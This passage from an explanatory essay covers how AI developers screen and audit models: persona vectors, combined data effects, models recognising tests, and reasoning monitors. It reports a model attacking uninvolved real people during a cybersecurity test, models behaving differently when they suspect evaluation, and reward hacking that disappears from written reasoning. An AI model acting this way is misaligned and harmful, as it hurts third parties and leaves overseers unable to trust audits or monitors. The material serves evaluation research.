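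An audit that finds something gives human investigators a transcript to start from. An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, so people should also investigate a random sample of the behaviours it cleared.

### Predicting what a dataset will do to a model

Developers can also screen for a behaviour before the model has learned it. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are used to estimate how a set of training data will change a model's character. To find one, they prompt a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it. They average the model's activations over each group of responses. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space that corresponds to the trait.

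To screen a dataset, they measure how far each training response lies along that direction, compared with the response the model would have given by itself:

predicted shift = average of (position of training response − position of model's own response)

If the training responses are much more flattering than the model's own, the predicted shift is large, and training will probably make the model more flattering. The comparison matters because some questions draw flattery from any model, so a response to one of them can have a high position without teaching the model anything new.

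Chen and colleagues tested three main traits (malice, flattery and making things up) on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The further a model had moved along a trait's vector after training, the more strongly it tended to show that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The prediction made before training was also a good guide to which datasets would strengthen the traits. In collections of real conversations, it helped identify examples that strengthened a trait, even among those left after an AI judge had removed the openly bad ones.

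The method takes less compute than training the model and then auditing it, but it needs a vector for each trait, so it can't detect a change that nobody thought to measure. Averaging over examples also assumes that each one acts independently, as Joback's boiling-point formula does for groups of atoms. Data that are harmless alone can act in combination, so screening items one at a time can mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 600 requests from "Michael" answered with archaic bird names, which had little effect. After they added 20,000 requests from other users answered with modern names, 72% of the model's responses to Michael had a 19th-century persona.

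### When the model recognises the test

A language model can respond to signs that it is being tested, so its behaviour in a test, unlike a solvent's boiling point, may differ from its behaviour in use.

Recent models often consider that they might be under evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

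Suppose a model always behaves well when it detects a possible test, and it detects one in 96% of 10,000 trials, none of which shows the bad behaviour. Only the other 400 trials are evidence about ordinary use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the behaviour's rate of 3 in 400, or 0.75%, instead of 0.03%. Over a billion uses, that is up to 7.5 million cases instead of 300,000. Running more trials of the same kind would be very inefficient, since 24 out of every 25 would add no evidence about ordinary use.

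That is a pessimistic assumption, because a model can consider that it is in a test and still behave as it normally would. Anthropic has tried to find out how often the thought changes behaviour by examining the model's internals, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) discusses the results. In 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

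In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

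A developer therefore can't assume that a model's recognition of a test only hides bad behaviour, or dismiss a bad result because the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such results as important evidence of alignment failures. A model that behaves well may still be doing so only because it believes it is in a test.

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its scenarios more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. OpenAI's replays have an advantage because their prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues found that their models took replayed conversations for tests about as often as real ones, and much less often than traditional evaluations. But replay can't safely recreate every dangerous situation, and most past conversations never gave the model an opportunity to do serious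 harm.

### When training acts on the signal

Training can also change how well an estimate predicts a behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often reveals shortcuts that are not visible in the answer alone. Reading it is therefore a quick way to screen for reward hacking, but only as long as the shortcuts keep appearing in the reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would have had a recall of about 89% at the start of the run and 64%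 at the end.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. A team that looked only at the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. The run was small and did not produce a released model, but a comparison supports the explanation. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google cites results like these as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

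Other models may be able to change their reasoning without any such accident. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

A developer can weaken a screen even without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten versions all misbehave in 5% of conversations, and the developer audits each one with 100 conversations and releases the version with the fewest failures. The lowest of the ten results will average about 2%, although the released model is no better than the others. This is the optimizer's curse again, and a fresh audit of the chosen version would correct the estimate.

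A new audit of the same kind is not enough if training has taught the model to pass that kind of audit. The developer then needs a test that was not used in training and that measures the behaviour differently. In Google's case, the developer could check the solutions themselves, which still contained signs of shortcuts that no longer appeared in the model's reasoning.
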